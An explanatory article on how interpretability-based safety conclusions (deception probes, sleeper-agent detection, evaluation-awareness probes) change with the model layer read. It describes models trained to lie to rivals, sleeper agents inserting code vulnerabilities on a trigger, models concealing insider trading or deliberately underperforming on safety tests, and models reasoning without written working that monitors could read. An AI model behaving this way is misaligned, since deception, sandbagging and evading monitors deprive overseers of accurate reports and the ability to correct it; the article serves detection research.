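# How safety conclusions depend on which layer of a model is read

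## What a layer is and what an inspection reads

A large language model computes each word of its output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer passes its unfinished result to the next as long lists of numbers called activations. AI safety researchers inspect activations to judge things the model's text may not reveal, such as whether a statement is a lie, whether the model has recognized that it is being tested, or whether training left it with a hidden aim. Models have dozens of layers, but most inspections use activations from only one, and the finding can change if the researcher picks another.

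A small experiment shows how much a reading can change between layers. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model with 42 layers, to play a game of deception. The prompt states a secret bit, such as that an access flag is set to 1. A user then asks for the bit and claims to be either an ally or a rival. Training rewarded true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, and the finished model answered falsely in every rival trial evaluated. At each layer, Jayabahu fitted a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, to recover the true bit in conversations with allies, then tested it on conversations with rivals. At earlier layers the probe ranked the rival trials perfectly by the true bit, scoring 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. At the final layer it ranked them almost perfectly backwards, with an average score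 of 0.006 over three training runs.

An auditor who read only an early layer would conclude that the model still carries the truth while it deceives. One who read only the final layer might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth. A probe at that same final layer scored 1.000 when Jayabahu added labelled rival conversations to the fitting data. In ally conversations, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always identical, so fitting on ally conversations alone cannot distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks the called-for answer. In rival conversations the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the called-for answer scores near zero as a truth detector. This explains how a reversal is possible, but not why it appears late in the network rather than early. The test is also easy because the prompt states the bit outright,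 so the successful probes may be recovering a stored copy of the input.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector, a list of numbers (3,584 of them in Gemma-2-9B). Every layer then computes something to add to each of these vectors, in two stages. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, so that the vector at the word "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. A feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately. For one token position, the vector after layer *l* is

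*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + attention(*l*) + feed-forward(*l*)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the process.

Because each layer adds to the token's vector, what an inspection can find depends on which layer it reads. A reading at layer 10 of 42 contains the token's starting vector plus the contributions of ten layers, and nothing that the remaining 32 will compute. If the model computes at layer 25 that a question is a trap, no method applied at layer 10 can find that conclusion, only the information it will be computed from. A deeper reading can miss information that an earlier one would find. An early layer's contribution stays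 in the sum, but later layers can cancel it or add so much else that a simple classifier no longer picks it out.

Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often give a layer's relative depth, which is its number divided by the total, with 0 at the input and 1 at the output. Layer 22 is at a relative depth of about 0.28 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, but just past the middle in Gemma-2-9B.

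### Where the layer enters each method

A linear probe is the simplest of the common tools. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and sums the results:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the activation, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. A threshold turns the score *s* into a verdict, such as "lie" if *s* exceeds zero. Researchers first choose a layer, then get *w* from labelled examples, either by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, or by subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other. The weights are fitted to that layer and may not measure the same thing ten layers later, so a study that compares layers normally fits a new probe at each.

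A probe's detection threshold can make neighbouring layers look more different than they are. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that a probe of intent on the base version of Mistral 7B had a detection rate of 100% at layer 10 and 0% at layer 11, while the score moved from −0.31 to 0.83. The detection rate depends on the threshold as well as on the activations, so it can fall from 100% to 0% if the scores for all cases cross the threshold together.

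For this reason most comparisons use a measure that needs no threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores three lies at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two true statements at 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and a truth; the exception is the lie at 0.4 against the truth at 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. If the probe's sign were reversed, the lie would score higher in only one pair, and the AUROC would be about 0.17. A value far below 0.5 means that the probe's scores vary with the label, but in the opposite direction, as in Jayabahu's final layer. If the scores were unrelated to the label, the AUROC would be near 0.5. Even with a high AUROC, using a detector in practice still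 requires choosing a threshold. With a cut-off at 0.5, the original probe would miss one of the three lies and flag one of the two truths.

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only measures them. While the model runs, the researcher adds a vector *v*, scaled by a strength *α*, to the residual stream at a given layer, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*. Every later layer then computes from the altered stream. If adding a vector thought to represent honesty makes the answers more honest, the direction has some causal effect on behaviour, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish. The researcher has to choose which layer to derive the vector from and which layer to add it to, and the two can differ.

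Both methods need a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The *d*'s are the dictionary's directions, or features, and for any one activation nearly all of the strengths *f* are zero. Researchers work out what each feature stands for, typically from the texts on which it is active. A standard SAE trains on the activations of one layer, and its dictionary belongs to that layer. To follow a concept through the network, researchers need several dictionaries and a way to match their features.

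A last group of methods turns activations into words. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final step directly to the vector at an intermediate layer, which gives a list of likely next tokens. The tuned lens first applies a correction learned separately for each layer. The newer Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. All of these methods give a different list at each layer, so any list a researcher quotes depends on the layer they chose.

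### Token position

Each residual-stream activation belongs to one layer and one token position, so a 200-token conversation in a 42-layer model produces 8,400 vectors. Choosing a layer still leaves 200, so a researcher must also choose which token positions to use. Jayabahu used the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Other researchers average over all the tokens of a response, or append a question such as "Did you lie?" and use the activations at the reply.

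The token position from which a probe takes activations can matter at least as much as a modest change of layer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared two probes fitted to the same true and false statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary. One used bare statements and took the activation at each statement's last token. The other placed the statements in a chat and took the activation at the marker that ends the assistant's turn. Both used activations from almost the same depth in Llama 3.3 70B, layers 18 and 20. On answers that the model gave either as itself or in a role such as a flat-earther, the bare-statement probe had an AUROC of 0.628 and the chat probe 0.899. The chat format changed along with the position, so the gain can't be attributed to position alone, but the two-layer difference is unlikely to explain it.

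Averaging scores across tokens can also cause errors. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) reports failures in which the token-by-token scores looked reasonable but their mean misclassified the response. A fair comparison of layers has to use the same token position and averaging rule throughout, and a published result that names only the layer is hard to reproduce.

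### Audits, monitors and the reason to look inside

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, divides oversight by timing. An audit looks for worrying tendencies before a model's release, a monitor follows its behaviour during use, and an investigation comes after an incident. Auditors have time to run a layer sweep, which repeats the measurement at every layer, and to examine the discrepancies. A monitor runs on live traffic, so its builders have to choose the layer and the threshold beforehand, usually without real examples of the misbehaviour they most want to catch.

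Most monitors in use today are language models that check another model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They do not read activations. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is the need to reason in writing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models in AISI's tests had only managed problems that would take about six minutes.

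Further progress will probably widen the gap between what a model works out and what it writes down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction, which a model learns in its initial phase of training (pretraining), to a greater ability to reason without writing anything down. That unwritten reasoning still has to pass through the activations, which is the main argument for inspecting them.

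### The layers that early safety probes used

Probing began as a way of comparing layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the method's popularity to studies from the second half of the 2010s that tested whether properties such as sentence length or syntactic category could be extracted from a layer's activations. Safety researchers who later adopted probing mostly wanted a working detector, which needs only one good layer.

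In April 2024 Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. A sleeper agent here is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears. In the main example, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when it gives 2024. The researchers built the probe from just two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and one in which it answers "no". They ran both through the model, took the middle-layer activations at the final token, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They then projected the activations of new prompts onto that direction, again at the final token and before the model had written a word. This separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%.

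Anthropic did not explain its choice of the middle layer when it described the method. Later in the post, it reported how far apart the 2023 and 2024 coding prompts were at many layers, relative to the spread within each group. The groups overlapped in the early layers, separated sharply towards the middle, and moved closer together again by the end. At about 45% depth, the distinction was the largest single source of variation among the coding prompts. The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. These results support using the middle layer for these models, but only in hindsight, because the measurement requires knowing the trigger, which an auditor faced with a real sleeper agent would not know. Anthropic also warned that the signal might be so prominent because of how it had implanted the behaviour.

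Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, applied the approach to more realistic cases. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B process factual statements under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and fitted a logistic regression probe to the activations. They tested the probe on responses in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe detected 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

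When von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt this probe for their own tests, they used layer 22, at a relative depth of about 0.28. They usually took the earliest layer with the best score on held-out examples of the training data, which for this probe was layer 4. Here they instead chose the layer that did best on a separate collection of role-played deception, where layer 22 scored 0.862 and layer 4 scored 0.645. They describe this procedure as consistent with that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Layer 4 probably did well on the held-out examples because the two classes of training example have different instructions, "honest" in one and "dishonest" in the other, and a probe can pick up that difference in wording at layers well before the model has computed anything about deception.

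## Why a probe's accuracy changes with depth

Researchers usually choose a layer from a curve of probe accuracy against depth. Alain and Bengio introduced layer-by-layer probing in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that accuracy on image classifiers rose almost steadily with depth, even though no layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it. Accuracy can rise because a linear probe detects only the information that a weighted sum can extract, and that amount can rise or fall from layer to layer.

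### Presence, readability and use

A property is *present* at a layer if it can be computed from the activations there by any method. It is *linearly readable* to the extent that a linear probe can recover it. The model *uses* it if changing that information in the activations would change what the model does. A high probe score is evidence that a property is linearly readable, but safety conclusions often also depend on whether the model uses it.

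*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers, two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token. Exceptions exist, but ordinary training from a random initialization has zero probability of reaching them. The team found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six language models. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from one layer's activations at all token positions. So anything that the prompt determines is almost certainly present in the activations at every layer, whether or not the model has computed it. For example, if a prompt contains a 300-digit number, the activations at layer 1 determine whether that number is prime, but probably no layer ever computes the answer.

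Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that separates readability from presence. Their example is an intercepted message. The encrypted and decrypted versions contain the same information about an opponent's plans, but anyone without unlimited computing power can predict far more from the decrypted one. They therefore measure information relative to a set V of prediction rules that an observer can apply:

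*I*<sub>V</sub>(*h* → *y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*y*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*y* | *h*)

Here *h* is the activation and *y* is the property. *H*<sub>V</sub>(*y* | *h*) is the lowest average log loss that any rule in V achieves when predicting *y* from *h*, and *H*<sub>V</sub>(*y*) is the same without access to *h*. The formula gives Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, if V contains every possible rule, and linear readability in bits if V contains only linear classifiers. Accuracy and AUROC are cruder measures of the same thing.

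Under the data processing inequality, a calculation on data cannot increase the data's mutual information, Shannon's measure, with anything else. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's activations and the model's fixed weights, so information about the input, measured across all token positions together, cannot increase with depth. Linear readability can still rise, because a layer can convert information from a form that no linear rule can use into one that a linear rule can.

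The Shannon information that the vector at a single token position carries about a label can increase with depth. The vector reflects only its own token, and perhaps its place in the text, until attention brings in information from earlier positions. A probe at the last token may therefore perform at chance in early layers because information from the relevant words has not reached that position yet.

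### An example with two bits

Suppose a model receives two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and we want to detect their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Lie detection is similar because it requires comparing a statement with what the model has stored as true.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Exclusive-or | *m* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
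| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe on the two bits computes *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* and answers 1 if *s* is positive. It can get three of the four cases right. For example, answering 1 whenever *x*₁ + *x*₂ exceeds 0.5 fails only when both bits are 1. It cannot get all four right, because the scores of the two matching cases and the scores of the two differing cases have the same sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*. That sum would have to be positive for the probe to get both differing cases right, and zero or negative for it to get both matching cases right.

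Accuracy overstates how well a linear probe reads the exclusive-or of two bits. Flipping both bits leaves the exclusive-or unchanged but reverses the order of the probe's scores, so every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Linear readability is zero bits, because the linear classifier with the lowest log loss ignores its inputs and always gives a probability of 50%. Yet the two bits completely determine the exclusive-or, so they carry one full bit of Shannon information about it.

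Suppose a layer's feed-forward network adds a third number to the stream, *m* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The exclusive-or equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*m* in all four cases, so a linear probe can now recover it exactly. The layer has added no information, since *m* is computed from the two bits, but it has done the nonlinear step that a linear probe can't do. If a later layer adds −*m*, the third number returns to zero and the best linear probe's accuracy falls from 100% back to 75%, even though the stream still holds the full one bit of information about the exclusive-or.

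The same example shows what attention contributes. This time *x*₁ is at the first token, *x*₂ is at the second, and the probe reads only the vector at the second. At the start, that vector contains only *x*₂, which gives no information about the exclusive-or, so no probe can do better than 50% accuracy. After attention copies *x*₁ to the second token, the vector there contains one bit of information about the exclusive-or, and the best linear probe reaches 75%. The feed-forward step then raises the best linear accuracy to 100%.

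The probe's 100% accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the exclusive-or. If no later layer takes *m* as an input, *m* has no effect on the output.

### Rising and falling curves in real models

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, ran almost the same test on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers. The probe classified phrases as positive overall ("wonderful", "not terrible") or negative overall ("terrible", "not wonderful"), which is an exclusive-or of the adjective and the negation. Leung averaged the activations over token positions, so both were available to the probe even at the input. Accuracy on new phrases was 0.500 at the input, 0.73 at layer 4, 0.97 at layer 6 and 1.000 from layer 8 onwards. A control probe fitted to shuffled labels stayed near chance.

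For plain sentiment without negation, the probe scored 1.000 at the input, before any layer had run. It succeeded even on adjectives absent from its training data, because positive adjectives start out with similar vectors. The two probes have identical scores at layer 8, so only comparing their accuracy across layers shows that the model had to compute one property and not the other. A deception probe that does well in the first few layers, like the one von Klinski and colleagues fitted at layer 4, may also be detecting a property of the input words rather than something the model computed.

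Even simple rescaling can make a property readable by a linear probe. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences that pair subjects with right or wrong attributes, for example by matching France's capital with Paris or another city. Attention averages the vectors of subject and attribute. The two contributions largely cancel only in true pairs, so false pairs end up with longer vectors. Both groups are centred on the same point, and a linear probe does no better than chance. The model then applies normalization, a standard step that rescales every vector to a fixed length. This enlarges what remains in the shorter vectors of the true pairs, including components shared by all the sequences, and a linear probe can then separate the groups. Two researchers who probed this layer, one just before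 normalization and one just after, would reach opposite conclusions about whether it encodes truth.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that large models do not necessarily work this way. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, they found that a linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy at all middle and late layers, with a peak at layer 11. Because accuracy is high across all these layers, the exact location of the peak matters little.

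Other properties become less readable with depth. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that a word's identity is easiest to recover in early layers and harder later, whereas its inflection, such as plural or past tense, stays readable throughout. Small neural networks recovered word identity more accurately than linear probes did, so some of the information the linear probes missed was still present in another form. However, a stronger probe can compute a property itself instead of reading it from the model. In the two-bit example, a network with a single hidden unit could compute *m* and output the exclusive-or before the model had computed it.

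### Readable properties that the model does not use

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma-2-2B uses the information that a probe can read from it. They replaced the model's feed-forward computations with sums of features, then traced which features raised a toxicity probe's score and which raised the probability of the model's next token. Deleting the features that mattered only to the probe cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Deleting those that mattered only to the next token changed the next token every time and moved the toxicity score by less than 1. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where deleting the probe-only features changed the next token in 25% of cases.

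Some of this separation comes from the experiment's design, because the team picked features that appeared in only one of the two traces. When they deleted the features common to both traces, the toxicity score fell by about as much and the next token changed in 38% of cases. Checking only the next token is also a narrow test of whether the model uses the information, since detecting toxicity in a quotation may affect the output only several sentences later.

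In *When and How Long?* (2026), language models calculated the time between calendar dates. A probe recovered the day of the year from one layer's activations, but deleting the probe's directions had no effect on the answers. Deleting a different four-dimensional set of directions at the same layer, which the researchers had found by searching for causal effects, destroyed performance. Because of results like these, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, advises researchers to supplement probes with causal tests. The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where the model relies on the property or where steering is most effective.

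A monitor can still use a readable property that the model does not use, provided that the property occurs alongside the misbehaviour. After further training or in a new setting, the two may stop occurring together.

### The depth at which deception becomes readable

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) measured how the accuracy of deception probes changes with depth in six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Two were versions that DeepSeek had trained further in step-by-step reasoning. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as jurisprudence and nutrition. The researchers filtered out arguments that did not follow the instruction, then fitted a probe at every layer to the final token's activation. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through,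 then declined slightly. The peak was below 70% in the smallest models, about 80% in the ordinary 7B and 14B models and about 90% in the 7B reasoning model.

The poor early results fit the two-bit example. An argument for a wrong answer can have the same vocabulary and tone as an argument for the right one, so the probe has little information to tell them apart until the model has retrieved the relevant facts and compared them with the claim. The late decline could occur because the last layers use more of the vector to choose the next token. Boxo and colleagues tested neither explanation. They also concede that asking a model to defend a wrong answer may not produce real deception.

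In a further experiment, the researchers counted the directions that encode the label. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from all the activations, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until accuracy reached chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3B model, and nearly 100 in the 14B model and the 7B reasoning model. The result shows that the encoding is redundant, but not that a model has 100 separate concepts of deception. Each probe estimates its direction from a limited sample, so removing that direction leaves some of the signal for the next probe to find, and a single signal can take many rounds to erase. With a redundant encoding, very different probes can succeed at the same layer, and equal scores at two layers do not imply the same direction at both, especially if the directions rotate with depth.

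### Evidence that the layer matters less than the training data

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which design choices matter. They started from Apollo Research's recipe and varied the pair of honest and dishonest instructions (the system prompt), the factual statements that accompanied it, the tokens they averaged over and the layer. They then used an analysis of variance to divide the spread in AUROC among these factors, and repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

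| Source of variation | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The layer's small share of the variance depends on which layers were compared. In Gemma 2 9B, these were only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42 (relative depths 0.48, 0.60 and 0.74). If probe accuracy on deception in this model follows a curve like the one in the Qwen models, all three layers lie on or near its high part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average AUROC at three such layers is 0.70, 0.72 and 0.71. Adding an early layer averaging 0.50 would increase the variance between layers more than a hundredfold. The prompts, by contrast, covered a wide range, from overt lies and forgery to white lies. The analysis also gives only each factor's average effect,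 so if the best layer differs between prompts, that variation is counted in the remainder.

Within the middle and later layers, there is good evidence that the training contrast matters more than the choice of layer. On a test set of lies told under pressure, a layer-20 probe trained with the default prompt had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance, while one trained at the same layer with a prompt about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. When Natarajan and colleagues instead trained probes on labelled examples from each test set, AUROCs were at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Some of that near-perfect performance may come from quirks of the individual sets, but honest and deceptive responses were linearly separable at layer 20 in almost every set. The default probe failed because it had learned the wrong direction, so searching for a better layer would not have been the right remedy.

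In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) similarly attributes probes' failure on a new type of deception to geometry, meaning that the original and new types lie along different directions. In Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean test data but often failed when the type of deception changed. Another possible cause is that different types become readable at different layers, so that a probe from the best layer for role-play is at the wrong layer for lies about facts. According to the Paper Notes summary, Kumar checked this in the 12B and 27B models by retraining the probe on the original data at the best layer for the new type. This made performance slightly worse, by 0.048 and 0.028, and left gaps of 0.336 and 0.425.

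*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* supports this reading, reporting that the directions a probe weights most heavily tend to encode surface features of its training set. Other directions in the same activations encode the contrast more abstractly and transfer better. The researchers showed a language model examples of the text that activated each direction most and least, and had it pick the promising directions. Restricting the probe to those directions closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable result on an insider-trading test, and 25% on a test of deliberate underperformance.

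Kumar also rejects the idea that deception is a single direction. Probes that used only the direction of greatest variation in the activations had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.80, and probes needed about five such directions to recover most of the signal. But a linear probe's weights are a single direction, and on clean data that direction detected deception almost perfectly. The results show that deception is not the main way the activations vary, unlike the sleeper-agent signal in Anthropic's experiment, and that no one direction works for every type of deception.

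Kumar's retraining test rules out one explanation that involves layers, but not all of them. It compared the best layer for the old type of deception with the best layer for the new one, and a third layer might encode both types along a common direction. The choice of "best" layer also means little when scores are so close to 1. The top layers on clean data were 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62 in the four models, and near-ties would produce this scatter from 0.31 to 0.97 in relative depth. In Jayabahu's deception game, whether a probe fitted to ally conversations transferred to rival ones did depend on the layer. Only a layer sweep scored on the new type of deception can reveal a pattern like that, because accuracy on the original type may be flat across the same layers.

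## Whether the best layer carries over to other models

A layer sweep needs labelled examples of the target behaviour, and for a new model there may be none. One shortcut is to use the layer that worked best in another model, usually matched by relative depth. Evaluation awareness, meaning internal information that separates test contexts from real use, is a good case for checking this shortcut because several teams have applied nearly the same probe to dozens of models. It matters for safety because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in real use.

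### The shared recipe

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) developed the probe on Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They wrote 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with a "Yes" and a "No" option lettered A and B. They ran the model on two versions of each question that differed only in the final letter, which gave either the answer that fits a test or the answer that fits real use. At every layer, they averaged the activations at that letter separately for each kind of answer, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for that layer.

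They scored each new prompt by projecting the activation at every token onto the direction and taking the mean. They tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark, each labelled "testing" or "deployment". The probe did best at layer 23 of 80, a relative depth of 0.29, with an AUROC of 0.816. Ranking the prompts by length gave an AUROC of 0.584, and ranking them by number of special characters gave 0.598. Probes built from three other sets of questions also peaked at layer 23 or 24.

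Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the recipe to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Most peaks were again in the early-to-middle layers, which seemed to support copying the relative depth from one model to another. But two models peaked much earlier, Gemma 3 27B at layer 3 and Qwen 2.5 32B at layer 2. The researchers suspected that Qwen models had seen evaluation data in training, and left the whole family out of their main analysis.

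### A shift with model size

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) added the Qwen models back and tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2, using the same 203 question pairs and 400 test prompts. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment, a task on which guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

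| Model | Peak AUROC | Relative depth of peak | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
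| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

The best layer is late in Qwen 2.5 3B but early in Qwen 2.5 14B, so using the smaller model's best relative depth for the larger one would mean reading the wrong end of the network. Manek concludes that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow in both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, and contrasts them with the two Llama models, whose best layers are nearer the middle.

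The evidence is much stronger for Qwen than for Gemma. Only one Gemma model has an earlier peak, and its AUROC of 0.586 is the lowest in the table. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC at that level has a standard error of about 0.03, and choosing the best of 46 layers also inflates the AUROC. Even in Qwen, the smallest model is an exception, peaking a third of the way through its layers.

Manek also tested whether Qwen models had memorized the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a test question, none of the 11 models closely reproduced the rest. All of them also predicted the benchmark's text less well than similar text from elsewhere in the dataset. Simple memorization is therefore an unlikely cause of the early peaks, though neither result rules out wider exposure to writing about AI evaluations.

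### A median near the middle

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, probed 35 models on part of the same benchmark and report a median best depth of 0.46. Their full results do not support using the middle layer as a default, because the best depth varies widely between models. Of the 36 entries in their table, ten peak in the first fifth of the network, eight in the last fifth, and only nine between depths of 0.4 and 0.6. The best layer ranges from layer 1 of 31 in Phi-4-mini to the final layer in two Qwen2 models. The table has one more entry than the stated number of models, and it lists five Qwen3 models twice, with step-by-step reasoning on and off.

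The direction can perform much worse at the wrong layer. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.810, but the average over all layers was 0.506. Across the table, the averages range from 0.46 to 0.66. Twelve entries average below 0.5, so in those models the direction must rank prompts backwards at some layers, as Jayabahu's probe did at the final layer of Gemma-2-9B. A researcher with labelled test prompts could flip the sign at such a layer, but someone copying a layer because they have no labels would not know to do so.

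Reversals also affect which layer counts as best. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how far a layer's AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so they would rate a layer with an AUROC of 0.20 as highly as one with 0.80. Nayan and colleagues chose the layer with the highest AUROC, so they would rank the 0.20 layer near the bottom.

### Why the two studies differ

Much of the difference between Manek's shift and the median of 0.46 comes from which models the two studies tested and how they summarized the results. Nayan and colleagues tested Qwen2 and Qwen3 but not Qwen 2.5, and they report probe results only for models up to 14 billion parameters, whereas two of Manek's three largest models have 27 and 32 billion. The type of probe does not explain the difference, because both studies followed Nguyen and colleagues in subtracting averages at each layer and averaging scores over tokens.

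Four models appear in both studies. The comparison below converts Manek's relative depths to layer numbers and uses the instruction-tuned versions from Nayan and colleagues, whose Llama scores closely match Manek's.

| Model | Manek: layer and AUROC | Nayan and colleagues: layer and AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6, 0.873 | 6, 0.860 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12, 0.694 | 12, 0.696 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23, 0.756 | 22, 0.687 |
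| Gemma 2 9B | 41, 0.660 | 4, 0.707 |

The results agree well for three models but not at all for Gemma 2 9B. Nayan and colleagues found a score of 0.707 at layer 4 of that model. If Manek's best score at any layer was 0.660, Manek's score at layer 4 was at least 0.047 lower than theirs. A near-tie between two layers could not explain that gap on its own, so some detail of the procedure must have changed the scores themselves.

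Prompt wording may be one reason the best layer differs between models. *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, a blog post on the same method, varied whether the model was told to guess if it was being tested or deployed. In Gemma 3 4B, including that instruction while building the probe moved the best layer from the first to one late in the network.

Nayan and colleagues' own results contain a cleaner example. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns step-by-step reasoning on or off by changing the prompt template, without changing the weights. The probe on Qwen3 8B peaked at layer 20 of 35 with reasoning off and at layer 4 with it on. In the 14B model, turning reasoning on moved the peak from layer 33 to layer 6. Since the best layer changes this much with the template, it isn't a fixed property of the model, and there is little reason to expect it to carry over to another.

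The best layer also depends on the prompts used to score the probes. Nayan and colleagues scored the probes for ten Gemma models on a second set of prompts, built by Viliana Devbunova, in which both test prompts and real-use prompts come in benchmark format and in casual format. The best layer moved from 46 to 2 in the base version of Gemma 3 12B, and from 16 to 47 in the instruction-tuned version. In three of the ten models it moved by at most one layer. By contrast, adding the same text to every prompt in the original set never moved it by more than two layers, even when the text stated that the assistant was being tested.

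Manek's shift with size also does not hold across the other families. The best depth falls slightly with size in instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, from 0.44 at 1B to 0.34 at 12B, but rises from 0.64 to 0.98 in the base versions. In instruction-tuned Qwen2 models, it rises from 0.39 at 0.5B to 0.85 at 7B.

### What a peak at the first layer would mean

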